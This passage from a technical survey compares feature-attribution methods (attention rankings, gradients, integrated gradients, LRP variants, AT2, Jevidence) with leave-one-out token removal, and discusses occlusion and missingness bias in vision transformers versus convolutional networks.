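Zeroing a token's value vector in some heads also differs from leave-one-out, because the token stays in the text, still receives attention and keeps its residual connection. The test is also close to the measure it evaluates, since contribution weights estimate a vector's share of a layer's attention output and the test deletes that vector from the output. The comparison included only attention-based measures, so it doesn't show whether contribution weights would match the ranking from deleting the problem's tokens one at a time.

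### Masking image tokens inside attention

Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, ran a similar test on vision transformers, which cut an image into small square patches and process each patch as a token. Their measure, TokenRank, adapts Google's PageRank algorithm by replacing web pages with tokens and links with attention. A token ranks highly if highly ranked tokens attend to it.

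To compute it, one starts with equal scores for all tokens and multiplies them by a head's attention matrix again and again until they stop changing. In the first layer of the "dull film" example, "dull" receives weights of 0.8 and 0.6, an average of 0.70. Its TokenRank is 0.75, because "dull" attends mostly to itself and its own attention counts for more with each repetition. (The method also mixes in a small chance of jumping to a random token, which this example leaves out.)

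Erel and colleagues masked the highest-ranked image tokens by setting the attention they receive to zero, and measured how quickly classification accuracy fell on 5,000 photographs. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve as a fraction of the original accuracy, so lower is better. Each column averages several models of one family:

| Ranking | ViT | CLIP | DINOv1 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
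| TokenRank | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Total attention received | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Attention from the center patch | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

TokenRank did best in all four families, but its lead over the next-best ranking exceeded 0.01 only for DINOv2. Raw attention beat random order by a far larger margin, so it contains information about which image tokens a model needs, at least when the test removes them inside the attention layers. As in the GSM8K test, Erel and colleagues did not mask the tokens that serve the whole image, because masking those caused a massive drop in accuracy. They compared TokenRank only with other attention-based rankings and with random order.

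TokenRank also multiplies by the same attention matrix repeatedly, whereas the network applies each matrix once and then moves on to a layer with different weights. Rollout follows the order of the layers but ignores the value vectors, while contribution weights include the value vectors but cover one layer at a time. AT2, the method mentioned earlier for scoring prompts, uses measured removals to learn how much to rely on each head.

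Raw attention weights rank tokens better than chance, but the evidence is strong enough to reject the usual reading of a heatmap. A high weight on "waste" does not establish that the prediction depended on "waste", and for a short review, 51 forward passes would measure that directly. Corrected weights may still turn out to be a good substitute where leave-one-out would take too much compute. Abnar and Zuidema's correlation of 0.71 is encouraging, but it comes from a six-layer model with a single grammatical task. The later corrections predicted the effects of interfering with attention well, but that is an easier test than predicting the effect of removing a token from the input.

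## Cheaper estimates of removal effects

Computing leave-one-out scores for a 10,000-token prompt takes 10,001 forward passes, each over nearly the whole prompt. Faster methods run the model on the intact prompt and use the resulting values to estimate the effect of each removal. Most take about as much compute as a few forward passes. Their estimates vary a great deal in how well they match the effects of real removals.

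### Gradient times input

Suppose that removing token $i$ means replacing its embedding $x_i$ with zeros. The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ gives the rate at which the output changes as each number in the embedding changes. If the output kept changing at that rate all the way down to zero, the leave-one-out score would be

$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}) \approx x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

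This estimate, called gradient times input, is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for every token, whether the prompt has 50 tokens or 10,000. Feng and colleagues used the same estimate for input reduction.

Gradient times input is exact if the output is a linear function of the embedding. It fails when the output is saturated (flattened out). Suppose that one word adds 8 to the log-odds of "positive" and nothing else in the text matters. The probability of "positive" is 0.9997, and its slope with respect to the log-odds is about 0.0003. Multiplying the slope by 8 gives the word a score of about 0.003. Removing the word lowers the probability to 0.5, so its leave-one-out score is about 0.50.

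Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, point out that log-probability has the same problem. When a language model is nearly certain of the next token, the gradients for all the earlier tokens approach zero, so they all look unimportant. Using log-odds avoids the problem in this example and gives the correct estimate of 8. But changing the output scale doesn't fix saturation inside the network, where activation functions and softmax also flatten out.

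### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages the slope over the whole path from a blank input $x'$ to the real one, instead of using only the slope at the end:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example with one important word, this gives 0.50, the correct answer. Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at a number of points. Each point takes a forward and a backward pass, so 50 points take about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

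With several inputs, however, integrated gradients does not measure the effect of removing one token, because its path blanks out all the tokens together and so passes through inputs in which every word is partly missing. The table shows the difference for three simple functions, where a value of 0 means the word is absent. The last two rows are smooth versions of the either-word and both-words classifiers.

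| Function and input | Leave-one-out | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x), with x = 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| min(1, x + y), with x = y = 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| x × y, with x = y = 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |

Gradient times input fails on the saturated word in the first row but matches leave-one-out in the other two rows. Integrated gradients matches leave-one-out in the first row but gives the Shapley values in the other two. Those values may still explain the functions well, but they are poor estimates of the effect of removing one word.

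### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, works backward from the output. It divides the output among the last layer's inputs, divides each of those shares among the previous layer's inputs, and continues until it reaches the embeddings. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the shares in each layer, called relevances, should add up to the logit of the prediction. This requirement is called conservation.

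In a linear layer, the usual rule divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. If input $i$ has the value $x_i$ and reaches neuron $j$ with weight $w_{ij}$, its relevance is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

For example, a neuron that receives 6 from one input and −2 from another has the value 4. If the neuron's relevance is also 4, the inputs get relevances of 6 and −2. If its relevance is 2, they get 3 and −1. Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. An activation function has one input and one output, so the relevance passes through it unchanged.

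Conservation requires LRP scores to add up to the output. Leave-one-out scores need not, so LRP can't reproduce them exactly. It could still rank the tokens in the same order, or give scores roughly proportional to the leave-one-out scores.

### Two versions for transformers

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed that gradient times input can be written as a form of LRP, and found two parts of a transformer where it breaks conservation.

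One is layer normalization, the rescaling step that subtracts the mean of a set of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. It turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), and it turns (6, 2) into (1, −1) as well. Since making the whole vector slightly longer or shorter has no effect, the gradient in that direction is zero, and gradient times input adds up to almost nothing. Ali and colleagues proved that the total relevance shrinks by a factor of

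$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(x)}{\epsilon + \text{Var}(x)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of one millionth, only about a millionth of the relevance remains.

The other is the attention head. A token affects the head's output through its value vector and also through the attention weights, which depend on its key and query. The gradient includes both effects, and their total generally differs from the relevance the head received. The final scores therefore give some heads too much weight and others too little.

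Ali and colleagues solve this by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants, fixed at their values from the original run. Both steps are then linear, so ordinary gradient times input conserves relevance through them. The change takes a few lines of code and makes the calculation slightly faster. Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation".

To test it, they replaced every token with a token for unknown words, restored the original tokens in order of importance, and measured the area under the curve of the correct label's probability. Higher is better:

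| Ranking | SST-2 reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.664 | 0.673 |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| With fixed attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| With fixed standard deviation | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| With both fixed | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from layer normalization. Fixing only the attention weights helped slightly on one dataset and hurt slightly on the other.

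Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object to leaving the attention weights out. A word such as "not" could matter mainly because it changes which words the others attend to, and CP-LRP gives it no credit for that. Their method, AttnLRP, splits the relevance of each product of an attention weight and a value equally between the two. It then passes the attention weight's half back through softmax to the raw scores:

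$$R(s_i) = s_i\Big(R(a_i) - a_i \sum_j R(a_j)\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the raw score for token $i$ and $a_i$ is its attention weight. Each raw score is the product of a query and a key, so AttnLRP again gives half of the relevance to the query and half to the key.

Achtibat and colleagues ran an erasure test on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They removed the highest-ranked tokens first, then repeated the test with the lowest-ranked tokens first, and measured the area between the two curves:

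| Method | IMDB reviews | Next word on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |

AtMan suppresses attention to one token at a time, so it needs a forward pass for every token. AttnLRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass when it recomputes intermediate values to save memory. It did much better than AtMan on a test that removes many tokens together, but this doesn't show that it accurately estimates the effect of removing a single token.

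Both versions also leave out position information. According to *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025), existing LRP methods for transformers ignore it entirely, which violates conservation. A token that matters because of its position may therefore get too little credit.

### Comparing the estimates with real removals

You et al. compared these methods directly with leave-one-out. Their example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 uses AttnLRP's rule of splitting products equally, and LRP's scores in it depended on how the product was grouped. They wanted to know whether grouping also affects the scores in a trained network.

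Without softmax, attention gives the same result whether it multiplies the queries by the keys first or the keys by the values first. You and colleagues built one small network for each order, gave both the same weights, and trained them to recognize handwritten digits. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients each gave the pixels identical scores in the two networks. AttnLRP's scores had a correlation of only 0.79 between the networks, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out.

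Real transformers have a softmax between the two multiplications, so they can't be regrouped this way. The experiment shows that AttnLRP's scores depend partly on how the calculation is arranged, but it doesn't show how much this matters in BERT. Integrated gradients gives the same scores however the calculation is arranged, but those scores were still a poor estimate of leave-one-out on the digits, with a correlation of −0.37.

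You and colleagues next tested two BERT classifiers, one for the short Stanford film reviews (SST) and one for the longer IMDB reviews. They hid one token at a time from attention and recorded the fall in the predicted label's logit. For each review, they computed the Pearson correlation between these leave-one-out scores and each method's scores, and then averaged over the reviews. They also ran an erasure test like that of Achtibat and colleagues:

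| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Erasure test, SST | Erasure test, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

None of the methods is a good substitute for leave-one-out. Even a correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the scores, and CP-LRP lost most of its lead on the longer reviews. Rollout's 0.08 is far below the 0.71 that Abnar and Zuidema measured on their small grammar model, although they used rank correlations.

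Some of the lowest figures may be partly artificial. You et al. rescaled each list of scores to add up to one, which would reverse the sign of every score in a list with a negative total. Integrated gradients also did much worse here than in Zhou and Shah's deletion test, where it slightly beat leave-one-out, so its result may depend on the blank input and the number of steps.

You et al. blame AttnLRP's lower correlation on its softmax rule, which is another first-order estimate. If three tokens have raw scores of 5, each gets a third of the attention. Based on the slope of softmax, lowering one score to 0 would reduce that token's weight by 1.11, more than three times the weight it has, but the actual reduction is 0.33. CP-LRP avoids this error because it doesn't propagate relevance through softmax. But it also doesn't split products equally, so the comparison can't separate the effects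 of the two rules.

They also switched from AttnLRP to CP-LRP in only some of BERT's 12 layers. On SST, switching the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, while switching the first six raised it only to 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results support this less clearly. Switching the first seven layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, but switching the last two lowered it to 0.20.

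### Why an estimate can beat leave-one-out

In the erasure test, CP-LRP and AttnLRP both beat the leave-one-out scores they are supposed to approximate. The margin on SST was too small to mean much, but on IMDB CP-LRP's result was more than twice as good. This is possible because the tokens with the largest individual effects may not be the set whose removal does the most damage, as the examples of redundant words showed.

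The two halves of the test show where leave-one-out lost. On SST, it was the best of the five methods at choosing tokens that could go without harm, but AttnLRP was better at choosing tokens whose removal did the most damage. On IMDB, leave-one-out was worse than both LRP methods at both tasks. This is probably because long reviews tend to repeat their complaints. (For IMDB, the test also removed tokens in blocks of 16, although the leave-one-out scores came from single tokens.)

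CP-LRP's fixed attention weights may be an advantage when several words are removed together. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between "awful" and "boring", which both have a value of −3, so the output is −3. Removing "awful" moves all the attention to "boring" and leaves the output at −3, so "awful" has a leave-one-out score of zero. CP-LRP keeps the weights fixed and gives each word −1.5. These scores are wrong for removing one word, but they are a better guide than leave-one-out scores to the effect of removing both.

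A good result on an erasure test is therefore weak evidence that a method estimates leave-one-out scores. On SST, AttnLRP did best on the erasure test, although its correlation with leave-one-out scores was less than half of CP-LRP's. Anyone who wants a replacement for leave-one-out that takes less compute should check it against actual single-token removals on a sample of inputs.

### Decomposing the final vector

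Oh and Schuler avoid the backward pass by keeping the tokens' contributions separate from the start. Where an ordinary autoregressive model has one vector at each position, their version has one for every token up to that point, plus one for the constants that the network adds. Each layer transforms these vectors separately, and at every stage they add up exactly to the model's ordinary vector.

This works only if every step is linear, so Oh and Schuler take three things from the original run and hold them fixed:

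- the attention weights
- the standard deviations used in layer normalization
- the slope and intercept of the activation function at each neuron's current value

At the end, the logits for the next token are a sum of one contribution per input token, $z'_k$, and a constant term. To remove token $k$, one subtracts its contribution from the full logits $z$ and applies softmax again:

$$\Delta\text{LP}_k = \log_2 \text{softmax}(z)_y - \log_2 \text{softmax}(z - z'_k)_y$$

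Here $y$ is the next token being explained. Suppose that only "groom" and "guest" can come next, with logits of 2.2 and 1.7, and that "wedding" contributes 2 to the logit of "groom" and 1 to that of "guest". The probability of "groom" is 0.62. Without the contribution of "wedding", the logits are 0.2 and 0.7 and the probability falls to 0.38, so "wedding" has a score of 0.72.

Oh and Schuler describe the decomposition as exact because the contributions add up to the original output, but subtracting a word's contribution may not give the output the model would produce without that word. Suppose a neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and one word contributes 3 to its input while another contributes −2. The neuron outputs 1, which the decomposition divides into 3 and −2. Subtracting the first word's contribution leaves −2, but the neuron would output 0 if the word were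 absent.

The contribution to any one logit equals the score from Ali and colleagues' version of gradient times input, since both methods treat the same quantities as constants. Oh and Schuler's method also applies the final softmax, so its score is a change in log-probability, and it gives the contributions to every possible next token at once.

A single pass of this kind also takes much more computation than an ordinary one. With 10,000 tokens, each layer processes about 50 million vectors instead of 10,000, roughly as many as leave-one-out needs when the software reuses stored keys and values. For a long prompt and a single output, a backward pass takes far less computation. The decomposition's advantage over real removals is that the model never receives a text with tokens missing.

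Oh and Schuler tested the measure on the 125-million-parameter OPT language model, using news articles and other English texts. The measure's scores correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradient sizes. Oh and Schuler did not compare the scores with the effects of actually removing tokens, so the measure's accuracy as an estimate of leave-one-out importance is unknown.

They used it instead to study which earlier words the model relied on. The best predictor of a high score was how often the earlier word and the predicted word occur together in ordinary text, as with "wedding" and "groom". Grammatical links between the two words added less, and whether they referred to the same person or thing added least. When the model predicted a pronoun, the word with the highest score belonged to an earlier mention of the same person or thing only 26.6% of the time. Picking the most recent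 pronoun found an earlier mention 36.8% of the time.

### Learning which attention heads to trust

AT2, the method from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, uses real removals during training to learn how well each attention head predicts the effects of removal. It then estimates those effects for new prompts without removing anything.

For each head $h$ in layer $l$, AT2 adds up the attention that the answer's tokens pay to a piece of the prompt, and averages over the answer. Call this $A_{lh}(i)$ for piece $i$. The score is a weighted sum over all the heads:

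$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \theta_{lh}\, A_{lh}(i)$$

AT2 learns only the coefficients $\theta_{lh}$, one per attention head. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it needs 1,024 coefficients. Training starts with all of them equal, in which case the formula gives ordinary averaged attention.

The following invented example returns to the prompt "The bakery opened in 1990. It is on Mill Street." and the answer "In 1990". It has only two heads:

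| Sentence | Head A | Head B | Plain average | With coefficients 0.9 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bakery opened in 1990. | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| It is on Mill Street. | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

Head A attends to the sentence that contains the answer, and head B attends mostly to the other sentence. Averaging the two heads ranks the wrong sentence first, but the learned coefficients give head B almost no weight. Phi-3.5-mini showed a similar pattern when answering a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 focused on the three distances in the article, and other heads focused on apparently unrelated text.

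To learn the coefficients, the paper's experiments used 2,000 training examples with 32 random removals each. Each removal hid any given token from attention with probability ½. For each removal, AT2 adds up the scores of the remaining tokens, and training adjusts the coefficients so that these sums correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of the original answer. This takes 64,000 forward passes, but they are run only once, and leave-one-out would need about as many for seven prompts of 10,000 tokens.

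After training, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one forward pass. This includes recomputing the attention weights, which is often necessary because fast implementations of attention never store them.

The experiments compared AT2 with averaged attention, gradients and ContextCite-style surrogate models, which need fresh removals for every prompt. The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three question-answering datasets, and a small DeepSeek reasoning model whose answers depended on its own written reasoning. On both the top-$k$ drop and the linear datamodeling score, AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients, and did about as well as surrogates fitted to many removals. Coefficients trained on a general collection of instructions worked nearly as well as those trained on the task itself.

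The most informative result is for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly but AT2 did well using the same attention weights. The weights therefore contain a good deal of information about what removal would do, and averaging loses it by mixing useful heads with irrelevant ones. The raw heatmap is still a poor guide to removal effects, because nobody could have known which heads to use without the removal experiments.

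AT2 was also useful for shortening prompts. On HotpotQA, keeping only the highest-scoring passages and asking the question again improved the answers more than selecting passages with a 32-removal surrogate did.

According to the paper, a weighted sum of attention weights can't represent interactions between tokens or fully separate evidence for the chosen word from evidence for the alternatives. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, whichever word it then writes. Another limit is that AT2 learns from prompts with half of their tokens missing, so its scores estimate a token's average effect in such prompts rather than its effect in the full prompt.

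### Training on leave-one-out scores

*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) is a similar method trained directly on leave-one-out scores. It works with System One models, which are language models adapted to choose among fixed answers in a single forward pass, without writing any text. Like AT2, it learns one coefficient per head, which it applies to the head's attention from the last position in the prompt. It also learns a second coefficient per head for the average attention from a few positions just before the last, and this addition accounted for most of its improvement over AT2.

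The training set had 44,747 questions, with documents of about eight sentences or table rows each. Cheng and colleagues removed each piece in turn and trained the coefficients to match the changes in the chosen answer's probability. They then tested the method on 3,279 questions from seven other datasets, with documents of about 37 pieces. On the models built from Google's Gemma, scoring the pieces added 2–7% to the decision time, and the whole process was 33 to 36 times faster than leave-one-out.

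Jevidence also did better than leave-one-out at its main task. On 20 of 24 models, Jevidence's top-ranked piece was more often one that human annotators had marked as evidence. This is surprising for a method trained only to imitate leave-one-out, but Cheng and colleagues explicitly want to find text relevant to the question, whether or not it influenced the model's answer.

In their analysis, the two methods performed about equally well when removing one piece could change the prediction substantially. Jevidence did better when the document repeated the evidence or when the model could answer without the document. In the second case, a leave-one-out score near zero is correct.

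The same thing probably happened in an experiment with 550 questions about financial reports. Cheng and colleagues gave the model a proposed answer and asked whether it was right. When they replaced the correct number with a wrong one or with the letter "x", leave-one-out found the marked evidence much less often, with a drop of 60% or more in some cases, while Jevidence's results hardly changed. But a model can reject "x" as the answer to a calculation without reading the report, so removing a line of the report should make little difference. Jevidence still points to the line that a person would need to check the answer, which makes it useful for citations, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know what the model's decision depended on.

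## From masked image regions to removed image tokens

Most leave-one-out research concerns text, but image occlusion came first. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered parts of photographs with a gray square and recorded how an image classifier's output changed. The conference version appeared in 2014, two years before Li and colleagues erased words from film reviews. Vision researchers later adopted the transformer from language research, which allowed them to leave out part of an image without putting anything in its place.

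### Sliding a square over an image

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their classifier located the object in a photograph or guessed the label from its surroundings. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the intact photograph and record the probability of the correct label.
2. Cover the top left corner with a gray square, run the classifier again and record the new probability.
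3. Move the square a fixed number of pixels and repeat, until it has passed over the whole photograph.
4. Draw a map with one point for each position of the square, colored by the probability recorded there.

In *Visualizing the processing in the input*, Fleuret masks one image region at a time and subtracts each new output from the original one. The difference is a leave-one-out score for a region instead of a token.

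One of the paper's three photographs shows a Pomeranian with a ball. Covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest signal in one of the network's later layers came from lettering, but the output depended most on a wheel. Strong activity inside a network therefore doesn't show what its output depends on, which is also the problem with attention heatmaps.

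The size of the square and the length of each step determine the cost. For a square with sides of $k$ pixels that moves $s$ pixels at a time over a 224-by-224 image, the number of positions is

$$\left(\frac{224-k}{s}+1\right)^2$$

| Side of square | Step | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 32 pixels | 49 |
| 16 pixels | 16 pixels | 196 |
| 32 pixels | 8 pixels | 625 |
| 32 pixels | 1 pixel | 37,249 |

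A small square gives a detailed map but often misses evidence that appears twice. If it covers one of a dog's eyes, the other eye is still visible, so both eyes may score close to zero. A large square can hide the whole face, but it also hides some of the background, and the map can't separate their effects. Shorter steps make the map smoother but not much sharper, because the squares overlap. With a 32-pixel square and an 8-pixel step, most pixels lie under 16 squares.

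The choice of filler also matters, because every filler described here still contains information. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Zhou and colleagues replaced the gray square with random pixels in 2014. Other researchers have used black, the average color of the dataset, or a blurred copy of the region.

### Why a convolutional network needs a filler

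Zeiler and Fergus used a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixel values beneath it by learned weights and adds up the results. This calculation requires a number at every pixel, so the network cannot process an image with missing pixels.

The number in the gap then affects the result. Take a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbor, which makes it respond to edges:

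| | Pixel values | Filter output |
|---|---|---|
| Intact row | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Middle pixel set to zero | 5, 5, 0, 5, 5 | 0, −5, 5, 0 |

The intact row has no edges, but blanking one pixel creates two. Covering many squares of a photograph creates a grid of edges, and later layers may treat the grid as an object.

### Cutting an image into tokens

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied a nearly unmodified transformer to images. Their vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches that don't overlap. A 224-by-224 image has 14 rows of 14 patches, each with sides of 16 pixels, which makes 196 patches. Each patch contains 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels with three color values each), and the model multiplies them by a learned matrix $E$ to get a vector. It then puts a classification token in front, as BERT does, and adds a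 learned position vector to each of the 197 tokens:

$$z_0 = [\,x_{\text{class}};\; x_1E;\; x_2E;\; \dots;\; x_{196}E\,] + [\,p_0;\; p_1;\; p_2;\; \dots;\; p_{196}\,]$$

From here on the model treats the image as a list of vectors, and attention works on a list of any length. To remove patch 40, we delete its vector from the list after adding the position vectors. Patch 41 keeps $p_{41}$, so the model still receives the correct location for every remaining patch, whereas deleting a word from a text shifts the positions of all later words.

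Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, keep the token in the list but prevent every other token from attending to it in any layer. This gives the same output as deleting it, because tokens in a ViT affect one another only through attention. Removing an image token is therefore the same operation as hiding a word's position in a text, and it leaves the same kind of gap in the positions.

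A full set of leave-one-out scores for one image takes 197 forward passes. This is fast for a small model because a graphics card can process more than a hundred versions of the image at once.

### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured the error that fillers cause, which they call missingness bias, and tested whether removing tokens avoids it. (This is a different Jain from the one who compared attention with leave-one-out scores.) They mainly compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, with ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million. They trained both on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using only random cropping and flipping to vary the images.

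They then removed 16-by-16 patches from 10,000 test photographs, blacking them out for ResNet-50 and deleting the tokens for ViT-S. They removed patches in random order, from the most to the least prominent, and the other way round. ResNet-50 did badly in all three orders:

- **Labels overall.** With half of each image blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted toward a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". ViT-S continued to use all the classes about equally.
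- **Individual predictions.** ResNet-50 quickly changed its answers even when the least prominent patches went first. ViT-S usually kept its original answer after losing large parts of the image.
- **Related answers.** Jain and colleagues used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to measure how closely each new label was related to the original. Once a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's labels had largely lost any connection to the picture. When ViT-S changed its answer, the new label was usually related, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm.

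The same pattern appeared with a smaller pair of models, with three other convolutional networks, and with average or random colors as the filler. Blurring produced less bias in ResNet-50, but a person could still roughly identify objects in fully blurred images, so blurring doesn't remove all the information. Very large patches also caused less bias, perhaps because they create fewer edges for the same area.

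This comparison changes both the network and the removal method. To separate their effects, Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with blacked-out patches. It still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, and deleting tokens reduced the bias further. So a good part of ViT-S's advantage came from the model rather than from removing patches without a filler.

They also retrained both models on images with half of the patches missing. This removed most of ResNet-50's errors but hardly changed ViT-S. ResNet-50's original errors therefore came from a lack of training on images with black squares, as Hooker and colleagues had found with damaged pixels.

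### Effects on explanations

To see how the bias affects explanations, Jain and colleagues ran the surrogate method LIME with eight filler colors and 1,000 random removals per image, and checked whether different colors gave the same list of most important patches. They measured agreement with the Jaccard similarity, the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of 20 patches with 10 in common have a similarity of 10/30, or 0.33. Two random lists of 20 out of 196 patches would score about 0.05.

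For ResNet-50, the lists for different colors agreed barely more than random lists did. A map from a convolutional network may therefore depend more on the fill color than on the photograph. The ViT's lists were guaranteed to agree perfectly, since deleting a token involves no color.

In a more informative erasure test, Jain and colleagues removed the patches ranked highest by four explanations: the model's own, one from a second copy trained from a different random start, one from the other architecture, and a random ranking. For ViT-S, removing patches according to its own explanation changed the most predictions, followed by the second copy's explanation, and the other two changed few. For ResNet-50, all four changed predictions at about the same rate. Because any set of black squares changed ResNet-50's predictions, the test couldn't show whether its explanations were good or bad. After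 ResNet-50 was retrained with missing patches, its own explanation did best.

In another experiment, which is harder to interpret, Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the models still detected the other objects. The ViT's predictions changed less, which they count in its favor. But a model that uses a person as a clue to a surfboard should become less sure of the surfboard when the person is removed. Stable predictions show that removal did little harm, not that the model ignored what was removed.

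### How much of an image a transformer can lose

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) had already tested how well these models perform with missing patches. Their procedure, PatchDrop, sets the pixels of the chosen patches to zero. Despite the name, the model still processes all 196 patch tokens.

Naseer and colleagues blacked out a random half of each ImageNet photograph. ResNet-50's accuracy was then 0.1%, while DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, reached 70%. The larger DeiT-B fell from 81.7% to 75.5%, and it still classified 37% of the images correctly with 90% of the patches blacked out. They also compared each model's final vectors for the intact and half-blacked-out images, and found a correlation of 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50.

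The effect of the black squares depends on their position. A square that lines up with the model's grid covers exactly one token, while one shifted by eight pixels in each direction covers a quarter of each of four tokens. When Naseer and colleagues shifted the squares, most of the transformers still did far better than ResNet-50, but one large model, ViT-L, lost a lot of accuracy. Removing scattered individual pixels hurt the models more than removing the same amount of the image in whole patches, because scattered removal leaves no token intact.

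ResNet-50 is unusually fragile for a convolutional network, so these results are weak evidence of a general difference between transformers and convolutional networks, though they are often read that way. Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, object that such comparisons use convolutional networks with older designs and training methods. ConvNeXt is a fairer comparison because it uses only convolutions but otherwise resembles a modern transformer. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) includes ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and transformers in its patch-removal tests. At the heaviest level of removal in one test, accuracy was 1% for ResNet-50, 58% for the smallest ConvNeXt, 77% for ViT-S, and 88% for the smallest Swin, a transformer that limits attention to local windows.

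Ruiz and colleagues also tested a more natural kind of occlusion by moving an object, such as a stone bookend, across the front of a simulated kitchen scene. ConvNeXt and Swin did about equally well until the object hid most of the target, after which Swin did better.

Robustness to occlusion also depends on training. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) found that training with missing or replaced patches made both ViT-S and ResNet-50 much more robust. The DeiT models were trained extensively on altered images, which probably explains some of their resilience. It can't explain all of the transformers' advantage, because Jain and colleagues used the same simple training for both of their models.

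### Is a removed token truly absent?

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) says that a ViT can discard tokens entirely without causing missingness bias. Discarding a patch's token does keep filler, such as a black square, out of the model, and nothing from the patch reaches the other tokens. But the model may still not respond as though that part of the image simply gave it no information.

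An ordinary ViT always receives 196 patches during training. If half are removed, softmax divides the same total attention among the rest, so each remaining patch gets about twice its usual weight on average. Covert and colleagues warn that predictions on such partial images may not behave as desired, and found that training with randomly hidden patches was important for handling these images properly.

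For models without such training, they fine-tune a copy. They hide a random number of patches, from none to all, and train the copy to match the original model's prediction on the full image. The best possible copy would output the original's average prediction over everything the hidden patches could contain. Averaging over likely replacement words estimates the same quantity for text. As with ROAR, the scores then describe the copy instead of the original model.

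Medical images provide a further test. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a ViT correctly labeled "tumor". With irrelevant patches blacked out and the tumor still visible, the label changed to "healthy". They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each label before and after random removal:

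$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

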